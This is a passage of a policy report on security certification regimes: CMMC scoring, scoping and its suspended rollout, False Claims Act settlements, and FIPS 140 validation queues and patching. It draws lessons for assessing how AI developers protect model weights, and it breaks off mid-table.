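Level 2 added no new security requirements. GAO notes that the department has required contractors to apply the 110 requirements to CUI since 2016. A Level 2 certificate adds a reason to believe that the contractor applies them.

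Many of the 110 requirements are too broad to check directly, so NIST breaks them into smaller statements, called assessment objectives, in a companion guide, SP 800-171A. *The Definitive NIST SP 800-171 Self Assessment Template*, by Etactics, a company that sells compliance products, counts 320 of them. For example, the entry for requirement 3.13.6, reproduced in a dataset on Hugging Face, has two objectives, that the company's network blocks traffic by default and that it allows traffic only by exception. The assessor can examine the firewall settings and policies, interview the network administrators, and test the equipment that filters the traffic. If the company fails either objective, it fails the requirement.

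NIST says assessors can apply the guide with varying rigor, depending on the depth and coverage the customer wants. A higher EAL in Common Criteria means a deeper examination, whereas a higher CMMC level means more security requirements and, at Level 3, a government assessor. The CMMC level does not indicate how many firewalls or employees the assessor checked.

The 24 additional requirements at Level 3 come from the 35 in the 2021 edition of NIST SP 800-172, which NIST wrote to protect CUI in critical programs. The contractor must run a security operations center around the clock, though its staff may work remotely or on call. It must also have an incident response team it can deploy within 24 hours, search its systems for intruders who have evaded its defenses, conduct penetration tests at least once a year, and verify that critical software is unaltered. If damaging information emerges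 about someone with access to CUI, the contractor must protect its systems. Seven of the 24 requirements concern risk assessment, including risks from suppliers.

### How the Level 2 score works

A contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it does not meet. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* lists the deductions:

- 42 requirements cost five points each, because failing them could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI.
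- 14 cost three points each, because the effect would be specific and confined.
- 51 cost one point each, because the effect would be limited or indirect.
- Two cost either three or five points. A company that uses multifactor authentication only for administrators and remote users loses three, and one that doesn't use it at all loses five. A company whose encryption lacks FIPS validation loses three, and one with no encryption loses five.

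The remaining requirement is an up-to-date security plan, and the assessor can't complete the assessment without it. A contractor that met only this requirement would score −203.

A contractor that meets every requirement gets final status. One that falls short can get conditional status if it scores at least 88 out of 110 (80 percent) and commits to fixing the rest. It may defer only requirements worth one point, with an exception for unvalidated encryption, which counts for three. It can't defer six requirements: the security plan, limits on connections to outside systems, control of what the company posts publicly, escorting visitors, logging physical access, and managing keys and similar devices.

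The contractor then has 180 days to fix what is missing and pass a second assessment, which covers only those items. If it misses the deadline, the conditional status expires, and the contractor can't win new contracts that require the level until it achieves a new status.

These limits matter more than the total. A contractor missing 22 one-point requirements can get conditional status with 88 points, while one that lacks only multifactor authentication scores 105 and can't. This is sensible because a single stolen password may be enough to get in without multifactor authentication. But the limits don't help when the missing requirements are all worth one point. Suppose two contractors each lack five one-point requirements.

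| Contractor A lacks | Contractor B lacks |
|---|---|
| Synchronized clocks on its systems | Control over where CUI may flow |
| Privacy and security notices for users | Separation of duties, so that one person can't do serious harm alone |
| Password fields that hide what people type | Blocks that keep ordinary users from performing administrators' functions |
| CUI markings on disks and papers | Protection of its logs against changes and deletion |
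| Controls on internet telephone calls | Training to spot signs of an insider threat |

Both score 105, and both can get conditional status. Contractor A has minor gaps to fix. At contractor B, a dishonest engineer whose colleagues have never learned what to look for might be able to perform an administrator's functions, send CUI out of the company and delete the evidence. If the contractors assess themselves, they report the overall score to the department but not the result for each requirement, so an official comparing the two entries would see little difference.

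Contractor B's gaps would be serious for an AI developer, because RAND expects even SL3 to stop insiders. Anyone adapting this scoring to model weights would have to reconsider every value, and it would probably be safer not to add the values up. FIPS 140-3 avoids adding by giving a module the lowest level it earns in any applicable area.

A company can score 110 even if some of its security measures don't work. The assessor counts a requirement as met if it doesn't apply to the company, if the security plan describes a lasting exception to it, or if the company is properly addressing a temporary deficiency. Some flexibility is unavoidable, since a large organization always has something that needs fixing. But an outsider who sees only the score can't tell how much of it depends on exceptions.

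### Scope and enclaves

In Common Criteria, a vendor can exclude a feature by leaving it out of the Security Target. A CMMC contractor has less freedom, because the scope depends on where its CUI is. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024) sorts all of the company's assets into five categories.

| Category | What a Level 2 assessor does |
|---|---|
| Systems that process, store or transmit CUI | Assesses them against all the requirements |
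| Systems, people and sites that protect the company's in-scope systems, such as network administrators and security operations centers | Assesses them against the requirements relevant to that job |
| Systems that could handle CUI but that company policy keeps away from it | Reads the documentation, and makes a limited check if something looks wrong |
| Equipment that the company can't fully secure, such as factory machines and test instruments | Reads the documentation |
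| Systems that are separate from CUI, can't handle it and don't protect it | Nothing |

A company can therefore shrink the assessment by keeping its CUI in fewer places. Suppose a manufacturer has 2,000 employees, 60 of whom design missile parts. It can put their drawings in an *enclave*, a separate network with its own accounts and firewall. The assessor would examine the enclave and whatever protects it, and most of the company would stay out of scope.

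NIST explicitly allows this so that companies don't have to spend more on security than their work requires. It can also make the information safer, because fewer people and machines can reach it. The arrangement fails if information leaves the enclave. If a designer emails a drawing to a colleague in sales, the CUI is now on systems that the assessor had no reason to examine. The consultancy TrustedSec allows for this possibility in *A Vault With No Treasure* when it says that a company will "theoretically" handle all its CUI inside the enclave.

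TrustedSec also describes subcontractors that have no CUI but whose customers demand a Level 2 assessment, often because they misunderstand the rules. Such a subcontractor could build a small enclave, have it certified and keep nothing in it. In *CMMC Scope*, the same firm warns that the rule and the official guides sometimes contradict each other, so the boundary of an assessment can be disputed.

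If an assessment had to cover every system that handles an AI developer's weights, it would prevent the worst cases of a certificate that covers only the storage cluster. It would also cover partners that handle the weights. CMMC similarly requires a cloud company that holds a contractor's CUI to meet FedRAMP Moderate, a federal security baseline, or an equivalent. Assessors examine most other outside providers that handle CUI as part of the contractor's own assessment.

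Two of the categories would need changes. A policy that forbids putting weights on a machine is weak evidence that they aren't there, so an auditor should check those machines properly. CMMC does this only at Level 3, where the government's assessors treat such machines as if they held CUI.

The other problem is how CMMC treats remote desktops. A laptop is out of scope if it only displays a session running inside the enclave and sends keystrokes and mouse movements to it. That is reasonable for documents, since a thief who controls the laptop can read only what appears on the screen. But a researcher's session may have permission to move model weights, so the laptop should be in scope for the same reason as the administrator's laptop in the storage-cluster example.

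An enclave for weights would also be harder to keep small. The manufacturer's other 1,940 employees can do their jobs without seeing the missile drawings, but much of an AI developer's research and nearly all of its revenue depend on running its models. The developer would have to let many people use the weights but not copy them, which is the purpose of the restricted interfaces RAND recommends at SL3.

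### The attacker Level 3 is meant to stop

GAO describes the extra requirements of Level 3 as protection against advanced persistent threats. The rule defines such a threat as an attacker with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources" who uses several routes, including physical access and deception. The attacker pursues its goals repeatedly over a long period and adapts to the defenders.

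RAND's OC4 and OC5 both fit this description, and OC3's crime syndicate arguably does too, so the definition could cover attackers with budgets from $1 million to $1 billion. RAND's classes and the Common Criteria points rate one operation or attack at a time. The definition improves on them in one respect, by describing an attacker who fails, learns and tries again, as a determined state would.

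The department never specified how often Level 3 should stop such an attacker. In 2020 it said its top two levels were meant to reduce the risk. Almost any improvement does that, including one that lowers a state's chance of success from 95 percent to 90. RAND claims much more for SL4, which should "likely" stop most OC4 operations.

RAND's lists suggest that Level 3 falls well short of that. They place future adoption of Level 3's measures at SL3, as part of a defense against criminals and insiders, although the department intends those measures to counter states. Level 3 does not require confidential computing or hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and RAND expects both at SL4. Level 3 also lets the contractor isolate systems either physically or through software alone, whereas SL5 calls for storage on a completely isolated network.

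The department also left out 11 of the 35 requirements in SP 800-172. One of them was dual authorization, which requires two people to approve a critical operation. This may be the most important of the 35 for protecting model weights, because it would keep a bribed administrator from releasing a key alone.

Level 3 assessors also don't have to establish whether an attacker would get in. The contractor must conduct penetration tests, but it doesn't have to keep the testers out. A company whose testers broke in could still meet this requirement, though other requirements would oblige it to fix the flaws they used. By contrast, a Common Criteria evaluator who found an attack within the grade being tested would have to fail the product. A contractor needs only 20 of the 24 points for conditional Level 3 status, and penetration testing is among the requirements it may then defer for 180 days.

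Much of Level 3 concerns detecting intruders and responding to them, which suits the information it protects. A defense contractor may have thousands of sensitive documents, so catching a spy on the second day can save most of them. Model weights can be stolen within minutes, while Level 3 allows 24 hours to deploy the response team. A certificate for SL4 would have to depend much more on measures that prevent copying or slow it enough for someone to stop it.

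## Self-assessment, outside assessment and the suspended CMMC rollout

For years, the US defense department let contractors assess their own security. It then authorized private firms to check them, but suspended the rollout in July 2026, four months before those checks were due to become a general requirement. CMMC's history therefore shows fairly clearly what can go wrong when companies assess themselves, but it provides much less clear evidence on whether outside assessors solve the problem.

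### Contractors that graded themselves

At first, contractors did not have to report how many of the 110 requirements in SP 800-171 they met. The inspector general's 2019 audit found gaps in basics such as multifactor authentication and strong passwords. An interim rule that took effect on November 30, 2020 (Federal Register, 2024), required contractors to score themselves on a 110-point scale and file the total in a government database. The department's own assessors could check a score, but they reached only a small share of companies.

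MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company with Army and Air Force contracts, filed a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. On a scale that goes down to −203, that meant MORSECORP was missing about 80 percent of the points, not the 2 percent implied by the score it had filed. It corrected the score in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

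In March 2025, MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million under the False Claims Act. The Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly bills it under false pretenses, and it gives whistleblowers a share of the money. The Justice Department has used it against other contractors and universities with defense contracts.

| Who paid | Amount and date | What the government alleged |
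|---|---|---|
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | $13 million, November 2026 | One company filed no current assessment, and the other filed one that broke the rules for assessments |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million, May 2025 | Raytheon billed for work on an internal network that had no security plan and lacked required protections |
| Penn State | $1.25 million, October 2024 | The university misstated when it would fix its known gaps |
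| Georgia Tech's research corporation | $875,000, September 2025 | It filed a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist |

The ILC companies' own consultants had twice told them that they lacked dozens of required protections. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government calculated that those findings would have resulted in scores of −59 in 2018 and 21 in 2024. The government did not allege that anyone had broken into the companies' systems, and the companies did not admit liability.

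Whistleblowers started all five cases, so the cases can't show how common inflated scores are. A company whose employees stay silent is unlikely to appear in the list. The Act also applies only to those who knew their claims were false or recklessly ignored the truth, so a small manufacturer that honestly misunderstands a requirement can overstate its score for years without breaking this law.

MORSECORP and ILC had both paid outsiders who gave them accurate bad news, but those outsiders didn't have to tell anyone else. Under CMMC, the private assessor enters its results in a department database, so a contractor can't keep a failed assessment to itself.

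### Two rules and four phases

The department needed two regulations to make outside assessment compulsory, as Mondaq's *Finally the CMMC Final Rule* explains. The program rule, 32 CFR Part 170, defines the levels and the assessors' duties. The department published it in October 2024, and it took effect on December 16. The contract rule, in 48 CFR, lets contracting officers require bidders to meet a given level. The department published it on September 10, 2025, and it took effect on November 10, starting a four-phase rollout.

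| Phase | Planned start | What it would add to contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 |
| 2 | November 10, 2026 | Outside assessment at Level 2 for most work with CUI |
| 3 | November 10, 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3, and outside assessment before the department extends certain existing contracts |
| 4 | November 10, 2028 | The appropriate level in every contract the program covers |

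The department could require outside assessments in individual contracts during Phase 1, and some companies got certified early. But Phase 2 was to be the first broad test of outside assessment.

### How a private assessor qualifies

Private firms called CMMC third-party assessment organizations (C3PAOs) assess contractors at Level 2. To become a C3PAO, a firm applies to The Cyber AB, the private accreditation body that runs the system for the department. DIBCAC, the department's own assessment center, then checks the firm's systems, which must meet every Level 2 requirement. This precaution is sensible because the detailed evidence an assessor collects about its clients' defenses would be useful to spies.

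The Cyber AB can then authorize the firm to start work. The firm has 27 months to earn accreditation under ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. Each assessment needs at least two certified assessors, one of them a lead assessor. According to GAO, a lead assessor must have five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit, plus a suitable professional qualification.

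The program rule limits conflicts of interest. Nobody may assess a company that they helped prepare for a CMMC assessment within the previous three years. The person who reviews the quality of an assessment can't belong to the team that did it. A contractor that disputes a result appeals first to the C3PAO and then to The Cyber AB.

These rules prevent an assessor from grading its own advice. But the contractor still chooses and pays its assessor, so a lenient C3PAO could attract more clients, as a lenient Common Criteria laboratory could. CMMC is more exposed to this problem in one respect, because a C3PAO issues the Level 2 certificate itself, without a certification body to approve its work. The department can send DIBCAC to reassess a certified contractor, and DIBCAC's result overrides the earlier one, but by then the certificate is already in use.

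The Cyber AB is also in an awkward position because its contract with the department is "no-cost" and it depends on other income, including fees from the firms it oversees. Until recently, its subsidiary also trained and certified the individual assessors. In December 2025, The Cyber AB announced that it was handing this job to ISACA, a professional association. The change at least separates the people who approve firms from those who examine their staff.

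### Too few assessors for 80,000 companies

The department estimated for the program rule that 76,598 companies would need an outside Level 2 assessment and another 4,000 with CUI could assess themselves. Together, these groups make up the commonly cited total of roughly 80,000 companies. According to GAO, The Cyber AB had authorized 92 C3PAOs as of December 2025. There were 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead a team.

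A certificate lasts three years, so once the program was fully running, about 25,500 companies would need an assessment each year. Each of the 290 leads would have to complete about 88 a year, or more than seven a month, which is implausible for an examination of 110 requirements. The number of leads would have had to grow several times over, even though the department planned to build up demand gradually and another 28 firms were partway through authorization.

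Accounts of waiting times conflict. In May 2026, experts told Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, that the program needed thousands of assessors to shorten waits and lower fees. Magna5's press release *The CMMC Pause is Not a Pass* (2026) claimed that many C3PAOs had had open slots for months because too few contractors were ready. Magna5 sells help with preparation, so it has an interest in blaming poor preparation. Both accounts could be true, because assessors can have open slots while companies prepare and then too many requests when a deadline forces companies to book at once.

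### What an assessment costs

The program rule's estimates separate the cost of self-assessment from the cost of hiring an assessor. They include the contractor's preparation and paperwork but not the security measures, which the department considered already required.

| Type of assessment | Smaller company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment, each year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
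| Level 2, self-assessment, over three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2, outside assessment, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |

By this estimate, an outside assessment costs a small company about $67,000 more than a self-assessment, or about $22,000 a year. That is a lot for a machine shop with a few defense orders, but far less than the sums usually cited in complaints about CMMC.

Those complaints often combine several costs. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, told Congress that he was quoted just under $200,000. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that this covered preparing for the assessment, paying the assessor and fixing anything that would keep the company from passing. Some of the money would therefore have gone toward security that the department already required of companies with CUI. A company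 that has never met those requirements may face their full cost for the first time under CMMC.

### GAO's warning in March 2026

GAO found that the department's plans for the rollout covered six of the seven elements of a sound strategy, including goals, costs and responsibilities. They fell short on the seventh, which was to identify outside events that could make the program fail.

GAO's main example was a shortage of assessors. It also warned that small companies might leave defense work because of the cost. A third risk was that the requirements would change. CMMC uses Revision 2 of SP 800-171, although NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024. The Cyber AB and its training subsidiary thought updating the courses and exams could take up to a year after the department switched to Revision 3.

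Department officials told GAO that they had not assessed such risks because the department could not control them. This is a poor reason, since the department needs backup plans for events it cannot control. Officials also said they could waive assessments if there were serious problems. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the underlying problems, and that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to document the risks and plan for them.

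### What stopped in July 2026

Four months later, the department gave the shortage as one of its reasons for suspending Phase 2. It issued two memoranda on July 13. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered the suspension and set up a CMMC Reform Task Force in one of them, titled "Removing Barriers to Defense Industrial Base Expansion".

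In the department's own news report, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026), Davies said there were too few assessors to complete the evaluations needed by November. She also said prohibitive compliance costs drove small businesses away from defense work. Michael Duffey, the undersecretary for acquisition, wanted to get equipment built faster and called the rules "peacetime paperwork".

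| Stopped | Still in force |
|---|---|
| Outside assessments at Level 2 as a condition of contracts | Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 |
| Government assessments at Level 3 as a condition of contracts | A senior official's yearly statement that the company complies |
| The later phases of the rollout | The duty to apply the 110 requirements to CUI and report cyber incidents |

The suspension also affected existing contracts. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm, told clients to expect amendments removing outside and Level 3 assessment requirements from their contracts and solicitations. On September 3, a further memorandum directed contracting officers to remove the third-party requirements.

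For now, the Department of War relies on self-assessments and what it calls "select government-led assessments". McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) adds that the department will use its own list of ten basic security standards as a practical benchmark. Contractors have therefore largely returned to the arrangement under which MORSECORP filed its score of 104, though they must now also confirm their compliance every year.

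### What contractors told the department

The task force had 60 days to review the whole program. Its instructions, as summarized in Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*, included looking for alternatives to third-party assessment. The department also asked the public for suggestions by August 14.

The Defense Department received more than 1,100 responses on CMMC reform, totaling over 10,000 pages. Davies said on September 9 that staff were still reading them, and that more than half the respondents favored pausing Phase 2 and "seeking some level of reform". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* reports that assessors asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules. Davies acknowledged that the department had not yet resolved this.

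The majority is less informative than it sounds, because people who wanted to abolish outside assessments and people who wanted clearer guidance for assessors could both have supported "some level of reform". The respondents were also self-selected, and many were not contractors. *CMMC Pause*, an account of Federal News Network's reporting by the security company Hive Systems, says that internal summaries the network obtained covered 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry.

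Those summaries only partly support the department's argument about cost. Some respondents objected to assessors' fees, but they also often mentioned software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Ending outside assessments would not remove most of these costs, because the 110 requirements still apply.

Davies promised in July to make the task force's report public, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Its conclusions have instead become known mainly through the press. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. By Hive Systems' account, they included the following options:

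- clearer marking of CUI, and clearer guidance on which systems need protection
- more consistent guidance for assessors
- credit for work that a company has already done under other security frameworks
- different deadlines for fixing certain gaps
- a move to Revision 3 of SP 800-171
- a narrower restart of Phase 2

The department has not decided on any of these options or announced a new date for Phase 2. Although the task force was ordered to look for alternatives to outside assessment, it kept a version of outside assessment among the options.

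Small contractors made a similar case to a House subcommittee on November 18. They said the government often marks whole packages of documents as CUI when only a small part is sensitive, which forces every supplier that receives the package to secure its systems. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia, said she can't simply cut the sensitive parts out of an engineering drawing, because a supplier that heat-treats the metal needs the details. Lattie, who wanted to keep the standard but apply it to the right information, said the task force had also concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

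Davies, who ordered the suspension, may not be at the department to decide what replaces it. In November, the president named her acting national cyber director. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* reported that it was unclear whether she would keep her job at the department.

### Too expensive, or stopped too early?

Critics who think outside assessment cost too much for what it proved can point to the prices, the shortage of assessors and the testimony of small firms. They can also reasonably question its value. Davies said that compliance "doesn't equal security" and that an assessment shows only where a company stands on one day. She added that CMMC neglected factory-floor machines, even though a contractor that can't keep its production line running is of little use in a war.

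But the same objections apply to self-assessment. A self-assessment every three years is also a snapshot, and it uses the same list of requirements, which still doesn't adequately cover those machines. The suspension saved contractors the assessor's fee, but it removed the independent check and kept the features that Davies criticized.

Opponents argue that the department withdrew outside assessment before anyone could see whether it worked. Arrington (2026) argued in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. As a former chief information officer of the department who helped create CMMC, she was defending her own work. The Cyber AB, whose existence depends on the program, told the task force that CMMC's market-based approach was "the converse of bureaucracy". MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, had less at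 stake and expected to undergo such assessments itself. In its comments on the draft rule, it called independent, in-person audits "a fundamental necessity".

Contractors' behavior since July offers some support for this view. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78.2 percent of respondents to a summer survey by the assessment firm Redspin were still working toward certification or already had an outside Level 2 certificate. Only 23.3 percent of the prime contractors were relaxing their demands on subcontractors. However, Redspin sells assessments, and the percentages suggest a sample of only about 64 organizations. Companies that have already spent money on certification may also want to finish whether or not it improves security.

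The stronger evidence is that the suspension came eight months into a three-year rollout, before the first phase that would have made outside assessments routine. There is no public evidence on whether certified contractors suffer fewer thefts than others. The department therefore could not have known that the assessments provided too little assurance for their price. It did have good evidence that there would soon be too few assessors, but a shortage is a reason to delay the requirement or to start with the most sensitive contracts.

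So the second view is better supported, though it means only that the experiment ended early, not that it would have succeeded. The department could still learn from the companies that got certified voluntarily, because its databases should hold many of their self-reported scores as well as their assessors' findings. If assessors regularly found serious gaps at companies that had given themselves 110, outside assessment would be valuable. The comparison would understate the problem, because companies tend to fix gaps before an assessor arrives, and the ones that volunteered are probably more careful than average.

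### Who could check an AI developer

CMMC ran short of assessors because it had tens of thousands of companies to check, whereas only a few developers train frontier models. Cost should also matter much less. At CMMC's estimated price for a larger company, an outside assessment would cost about 0.15 percent of what RAND says OpenAI spent on training GPT-4. An assessment against SL3 or SL4 would cost far more, because skilled people would have to attack the developer's defenses for months, but a company with the money to train such a model can afford the assessment.

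Having so few clients could also make an assessor reluctant to fail one. A C3PAO that fails a contractor can look for work among thousands of others. If five developers each hired their own assessor, a firm that worked for all of them and upset one could lose a fifth of its income. A ban like CMMC's on assessing recent consulting clients would not remove that pressure. It would help if someone other than the developer chose the assessor and set the fee, which would be paid from a common fund that all the developers contributed to.

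Government staff carry out CMMC's Level 3 assessments, an arrangement that may suit the higher RAND levels better. The department expected fewer than 1,500 companies to need Level 3, and there are far fewer frontier developers. Government assessors could also use classified knowledge of how hostile states operate, which a private firm may lack. But foreign customers might reasonably wonder whether an American agency that found a weakness would report it or exploit it, especially after Dual_EC_DRBG. A government can also withdraw its assessors as suddenly as the department suspended Phase 2, so it would be safer if customers or insurers could demand the same assessment in their contracts.

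Whoever assesses a developer's security should send the findings to a regulator or another outside body with the power to act on them. Otherwise, a developer could hire excellent penetration testers, receive a terrible report and continue to describe its security as SL3, much as MORSECORP kept its score of 104 for 11 months after its consultant's warning. The assessor should not publish the findings, because a list of unfixed vulnerabilities would help thieves.

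Employees would also need a safe way to report. In the five settlements, insiders reported the false claims, and the False Claims Act gave them a financial reason to do it. The Act covers only false claims for government money. If a developer misstated its RAND level to the public, but not in connection with a government contract or payment, an employee who reported it could not claim a reward under the Act.

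## How long a certificate stays true

A certificate can go out of date because the system changes, someone finds a new attack, or the standard changes. Every certification regime has to decide how long a certificate is valid and which changes should end it early. The CMVP, which issues FIPS 140 certificates, has struggled with this more visibly than the others, because vendors update software every few weeks and getting a certificate can take more than a year.

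### From the laboratory to the certificate

The encryption library OpenSSL released version 3.5 in April 2025, with new algorithms meant to withstand future quantum computers. In October, its developers and their testing laboratory announced that they had submitted version 3.5.4 to the CMVP (*Lightship Security and the OpenSSL Corporation Submit OpenSSL 3.5.4 for FIPS 140-3*, HackerNoon, 2025). According to *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026), the certificate arrived in November 2026, about 13 months after the submission and 19 months after the release. OpenSSL lists version 3.5.9 under the certificate, five small releases after the version announced in October.

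The laboratory tests a module and sends a report to the CMVP, and NIST bills the laboratory for the review. The module then waits for a reviewer. The reviewer sends comments, the laboratory and the vendor answer them, and the CMVP considers the answers before it finalizes the certificate. NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows each module's current stage and the date it reached that stage. On November 23, 2026, the list contained 183 modules.

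| Stage | Modules |
|---|---|
| Waiting for payment | 2 |
| Waiting for a reviewer | 12 |
| Under review | 71 |
| Laboratory answering comments | 50 |
| CMVP considering the answers | 22 |
| Waiting for a new submission | 15 |
| Final steps | 2 |
| Details withheld | 9 |

Only 12 modules were waiting for a reviewer, and eight of them had joined the queue less than a month earlier. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix companies, had waited between 11 and 15 months. Far more modules were with laboratories, including a Cisco router that had been at the comment stage since January. So a vendor's total wait now depends heavily on how quickly the laboratory and the vendor respond.

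It also depends on the testing before submission, which can take longer than the review. The sec-certs project keeps daily copies of NIST's lists, and its *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) shows that laboratories had 233 modules in June 2026. One of them, for a family of Oracle communications devices, had been there since April 7 and was under review by November 16. Alibaba's cloud encryption module took much longer. An earlier sec-certs copy shows it at the laboratory stage from August 18, 2025, and it did not join the line for a reviewer until November 22, 2026.

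### Queues since 2013

Long waits for FIPS validation date back to at least 2013. SafeLogic's *The Post-Shutdown FIPS Validation Queue* put the wait for a review at 7.5 months in May 2013 and ten months by that October, when a government shutdown stopped the work. In June 2022, NIST acknowledged "a significant backlog".

Estimates of the wait in 2026 conflict. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, written before the September deadline for FIPS 140-2, put it at close to two years before a review could begin. NIST's November list doesn't support that for new submissions. The estimate may describe an earlier queue, since the number of modules has fallen. In July, FedRAMP (2026), the US program that approves cloud services for government use, counted 285 modules in active review. The daily copies in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process* show 205 on August 16, and the November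 figure was 183. If FedRAMP used the same list, the queue shrank by more than a third in about four months.

NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* attributes faster processing mainly to interim validations, which began on June 6, 2024. A vendor that had submitted a module before January 2024 could choose a certificate valid for two years instead of five. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reproduces the CMVP's plan, which was to process the interim requests first, so vendors that wanted a more thorough, full review had to wait longer.

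*The NCCoE’s Automation of the CMVP* (2024), by the testing laboratory atsec, states that interim certificates provide less assurance because the CMVP reviews the submissions less rigorously. A Level 3 interim certificate still has the same level number as a full one. Its shorter life limits how long people rely on the weaker review, but it also means the work has to be repeated sooner. The first interim certificates were due to expire in June 2026.

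NIST's longer-term remedy is the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program (ACMVP), which is meant to let software handle more of the testing evidence and the review. According to atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* (2026), the project had produced a demonstration server and status reports by April 2026. NIST was due to present its adoption plan at a conference that month. NIST's overview of the program, updated the same month, described the benefit of automated processing in the future tense. The shorter queue in November is therefore probably due more to interim certificates and reviewers' work than to the ACMVP.

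### The end of FIPS 140-2

NIST had planned for years to stop treating FIPS 140-2 certificates as current after September 21, 2026, and to move them to a "historical" list. Federal agencies could then keep using the modules in existing systems but not put them into new ones. The move apparently happened on schedule, since *FIPS 140-3 vs 140-2*, a page from the cloud compliance vendor Knox Systems, reports that it took place on September 22. The page is not an official notice, but NIST's queue in November contained only FIPS 140-3 modules, as expected after the change.

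The number of certificates affected is uncertain, but at least 400 or so older ones seem to have still been active. NIST's overview gave a total of "over 1,000" active modules across both standards in April, and FedRAMP counted 614 full FIPS 140-3 certifications in July. The estimate is rough because NIST's figure is rounded and some of the remaining modules may have had interim certificates under the new standard.

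Those modules had not changed overnight. On July 1, 2022, NIST had similarly moved many certificates to the historical list because the modules did not follow its updated rules for agreeing on encryption keys, as FedRAMP's *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022) explains. Retiring old certificates is reasonable, since otherwise vendors would have little reason to adopt stronger requirements. But a buyer can't tell from the word "historical" whether anyone has found a flaw in the module. If NIST revokes a certificate, by contrast, agencies must stop using the module.

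FedRAMP gave three options to cloud providers whose replacement modules were still awaiting certification. They could switch to another module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate, keep using their old module, or start using the replacement before it was certified. They had to record either of the last two as an open vulnerability. FedRAMP said it "cannot and will not help" providers decide.

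### Patching a certified module

A certificate covers a particular version, so fixing a flaw can leave a module uncertified. Suppose a cloud provider uses a validated encryption library and someone publishes a way to extract keys from it. The library's developers release a repaired version the next day. The provider can run the repaired version without a certificate, or keep the certified version and leave the keys exposed.

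NIST offers lighter submission routes for limited changes, including fixes for published vulnerabilities, but these still take time. In the meantime, NIST holds that unvalidated cryptography provides no protection and that agencies should treat the data as plaintext. This makes sense as a purchasing rule because it prevents vendors from inventing their own encryption, but it is wrong about the risk here, since the repaired library is almost certainly safer than the certified one.

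FedRAMP's *Strengthening the Use of Cryptography to Secure Federal Cloud Systems* (2024) proposed making patches the first priority. The final policy, FedRAMP (2025), distinguishes an *update stream*, which contains the latest fixes whether or not anyone has validated them, from a *validated module stream*, which contains only validated versions. FedRAMP generally prefers the update stream, but a provider may keep a validated version that has a flaw if it has blocked the flaw in some other way. FedRAMP also acknowledges that validation testing can find weaknesses in new code.

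The policy also tries to stop providers from gradually abandoning certification. They must document the versions they use and choose a default stream based on a risk evaluation. Those on update streams must keep evidence that each new major version was submitted to the CMVP within six months of its release. If the CMVP then took as long as it did with OpenSSL, an agency's data could depend on that version for 19 months before it was certified. In the meantime, FedRAMP encourages automated testing of the algorithms, which can run on every release but doesn't cover the rest of the module.

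FedRAMP is phasing in new rules that vary with the type of certification. Under FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), providers in Classes A and B *may* use validated modules or their update streams, those in Class C *should*, and those in Class D, the highest class, *must*. Providers in Classes B to D have to document what they use. The rules become mandatory on different dates, and the grace period for the older certification path ends in June 2027.

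On October 5, 2026, FedRAMP added a note saying that an algorithm introduced by an update does not count as part of the update stream if no laboratory has validated it in that module. The note sensibly distinguishes repairing something that passed from adding something new, but it also delays improvements. By Hurst's count, only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026 covered either of two main quantum-resistant algorithms. A Class D provider that wanted the new algorithms in OpenSSL 3.5 could not rely on the older certificate for them, however good the code was.

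Some vendors promise to shorten the gap. SecurityInfoWatch's *Chainguard Moves to Close the FIPS Gap with OpenSSL 3.4 Module* (2026) reports that the software supplier Chainguard has pledged to fix every known vulnerability in its validated module, whatever its severity, and submit the update. Chainguard can't control how quickly the CMVP then acts on it.

An operator may not know which version of OpenSSL it runs. Hurst points out that a manufacturer can build one or more copies of the library into its own program, and updating OpenSSL on the server doesn't change those copies. An assessor who reads the version number from the operating system could find a patched, certified library while the program that decrypts model weights uses an older one.

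### How the other regimes handle change

The regimes differ in how long their certificates last and in who decides whether a change matters.

| Regime | Usual maximum life | What happens after a change |
|---|---|---|
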